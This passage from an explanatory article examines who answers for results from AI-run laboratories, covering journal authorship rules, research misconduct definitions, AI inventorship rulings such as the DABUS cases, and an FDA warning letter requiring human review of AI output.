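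Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* still describes the text as a draft. Scilife, a software vendor, reports that the agency aimed to send a final version to the Commission in the last quarter of 2026, though that step would not bring the text into force. The final wording matters to a drug company that wants an agent to release batches of medicine, but not to a university searching for catalysts.

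### Who answers for a published result

Journals hold authors responsible for papers. Under the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which many journals follow, an author must contribute substantially to the research, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work. The committee says chatbots can't be authors because they can't be responsible for the work's accuracy, integrity and originality, and it asks authors to disclose how they used AI.

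These editorial rules are not laws and bind only people who submit to journals that adopt them. If the investigator's journal has adopted them, he has to correct or retract the catalyst result once he learns about the 30% peroxide, even though the agent made the mistake. In the correction of the A-Lab paper, the researchers likewise answered for the software's analysis. The technician has no such duty unless she is an author.

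A false result is not necessarily misconduct. For research funded by the US Public Health Service, federal rules limit misconduct to fabrication, falsification and plagiarism committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and they exclude honest error. If the investigator never saw the peroxide record, he probably made an honest error, though he should have asked why the catalyst seemed ten times better than expected. If he saw the record and published the figure anyway, he could be guilty of falsification.

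The lost sample makes the situation worse, because nobody can repeat the measurement until the start-up produces more catalyst. The investigator could have published the result as provisional or waited for a second batch.

### Who can be named as an inventor

Suppose the agent had instead discovered a new catalyst that really was ten times as active. In US law, the inventor is the person who conceived the invention, that is, who formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. Tobias and Wahab report that the major patent offices agree that an AI system can't be an inventor.

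The main test came from Stephen Thaler, who applied in several countries for patents on a flashlight and a container lid and named his AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor. Two US courts upheld the patent office's refusal. An Australian court sided with Thaler in 2021, but a higher court reversed the decision in 2022. South Africa granted a patent, though its office didn't examine whether the application met the substantive requirements.

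These cases leave open the question that matters most for laboratories, which is how much a person must contribute to count as the inventor when an AI system helps. The US courts didn't have to decide this because Thaler said that no human had invented anything. Germany's highest civil court came closer to answering it in 2024, when it accepted an application that named Thaler as the inventor and stated that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention.

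US guidance has also changed since Tobias and Wahab described it in mid-2025, when the patent office required a person to have made a significant contribution to every claim. In November 2025, the office withdrew that guidance and returned to the ordinary test of conception, treating AI as a tool like any other laboratory equipment.

Under this test, a chemist who suggests adding cobalt to a particular structure and has the agent find the best amount has a reasonably good case for being an inventor, while one who only asks for "a better catalyst" and comes back a month later has a weak case. Someone who studies the agent's data and finds an unexpected use for a compound falls in between, and may be able to patent the use even if nobody can patent the compound. Laboratories that want patents should keep dated records of people's ideas, because naming the wrong inventor can invalidate a US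 patent.

Tobias and Wahab do not see how anyone could patent an invention from a laboratory that people set up and then leave to run for weeks. They worry that investors will lose interest, since trade secrets protect an invention less well and a patent on a later improvement wouldn't stop competitors from using the original. They also expect AI to make ordinary researchers more capable, so that more inventions will seem too obvious to patent. But if AI makes inventions much cheaper, society may not need to reward them as strongly.

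### No decided case so far

No court or regulator appears to have decided a case about an injury, a lost sample or a false result in an AI-run laboratory. This is only weak evidence that such laboratories are safe, because few exist, companies often settle disputes privately, and a workers' compensation claim may never lead to a published judgment.

The closest regulatory action is an April 2026 FDA warning letter to a drug manufacturer, described in National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026). The company had used AI to write product specifications, procedures and production records. The FDA found that it had broken the rules by failing to review these documents, and told it that an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any output from an AI agent. The letter isn't a court judgment or a final ruling, and it doesn't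 cover research laboratories.

The letter suggests how a regulator might treat the peroxide case, because the FDA held the company responsible for what the AI produced. It leaves open how thorough the review of AI output must be. National Law Review suggests that companies could review less as they gather evidence that a tool is reliable, but notes that the FDA's wording covers every output. If regulators took the same approach to laboratories, they would also have to check that reviewers weren't approving outputs without properly examining them.
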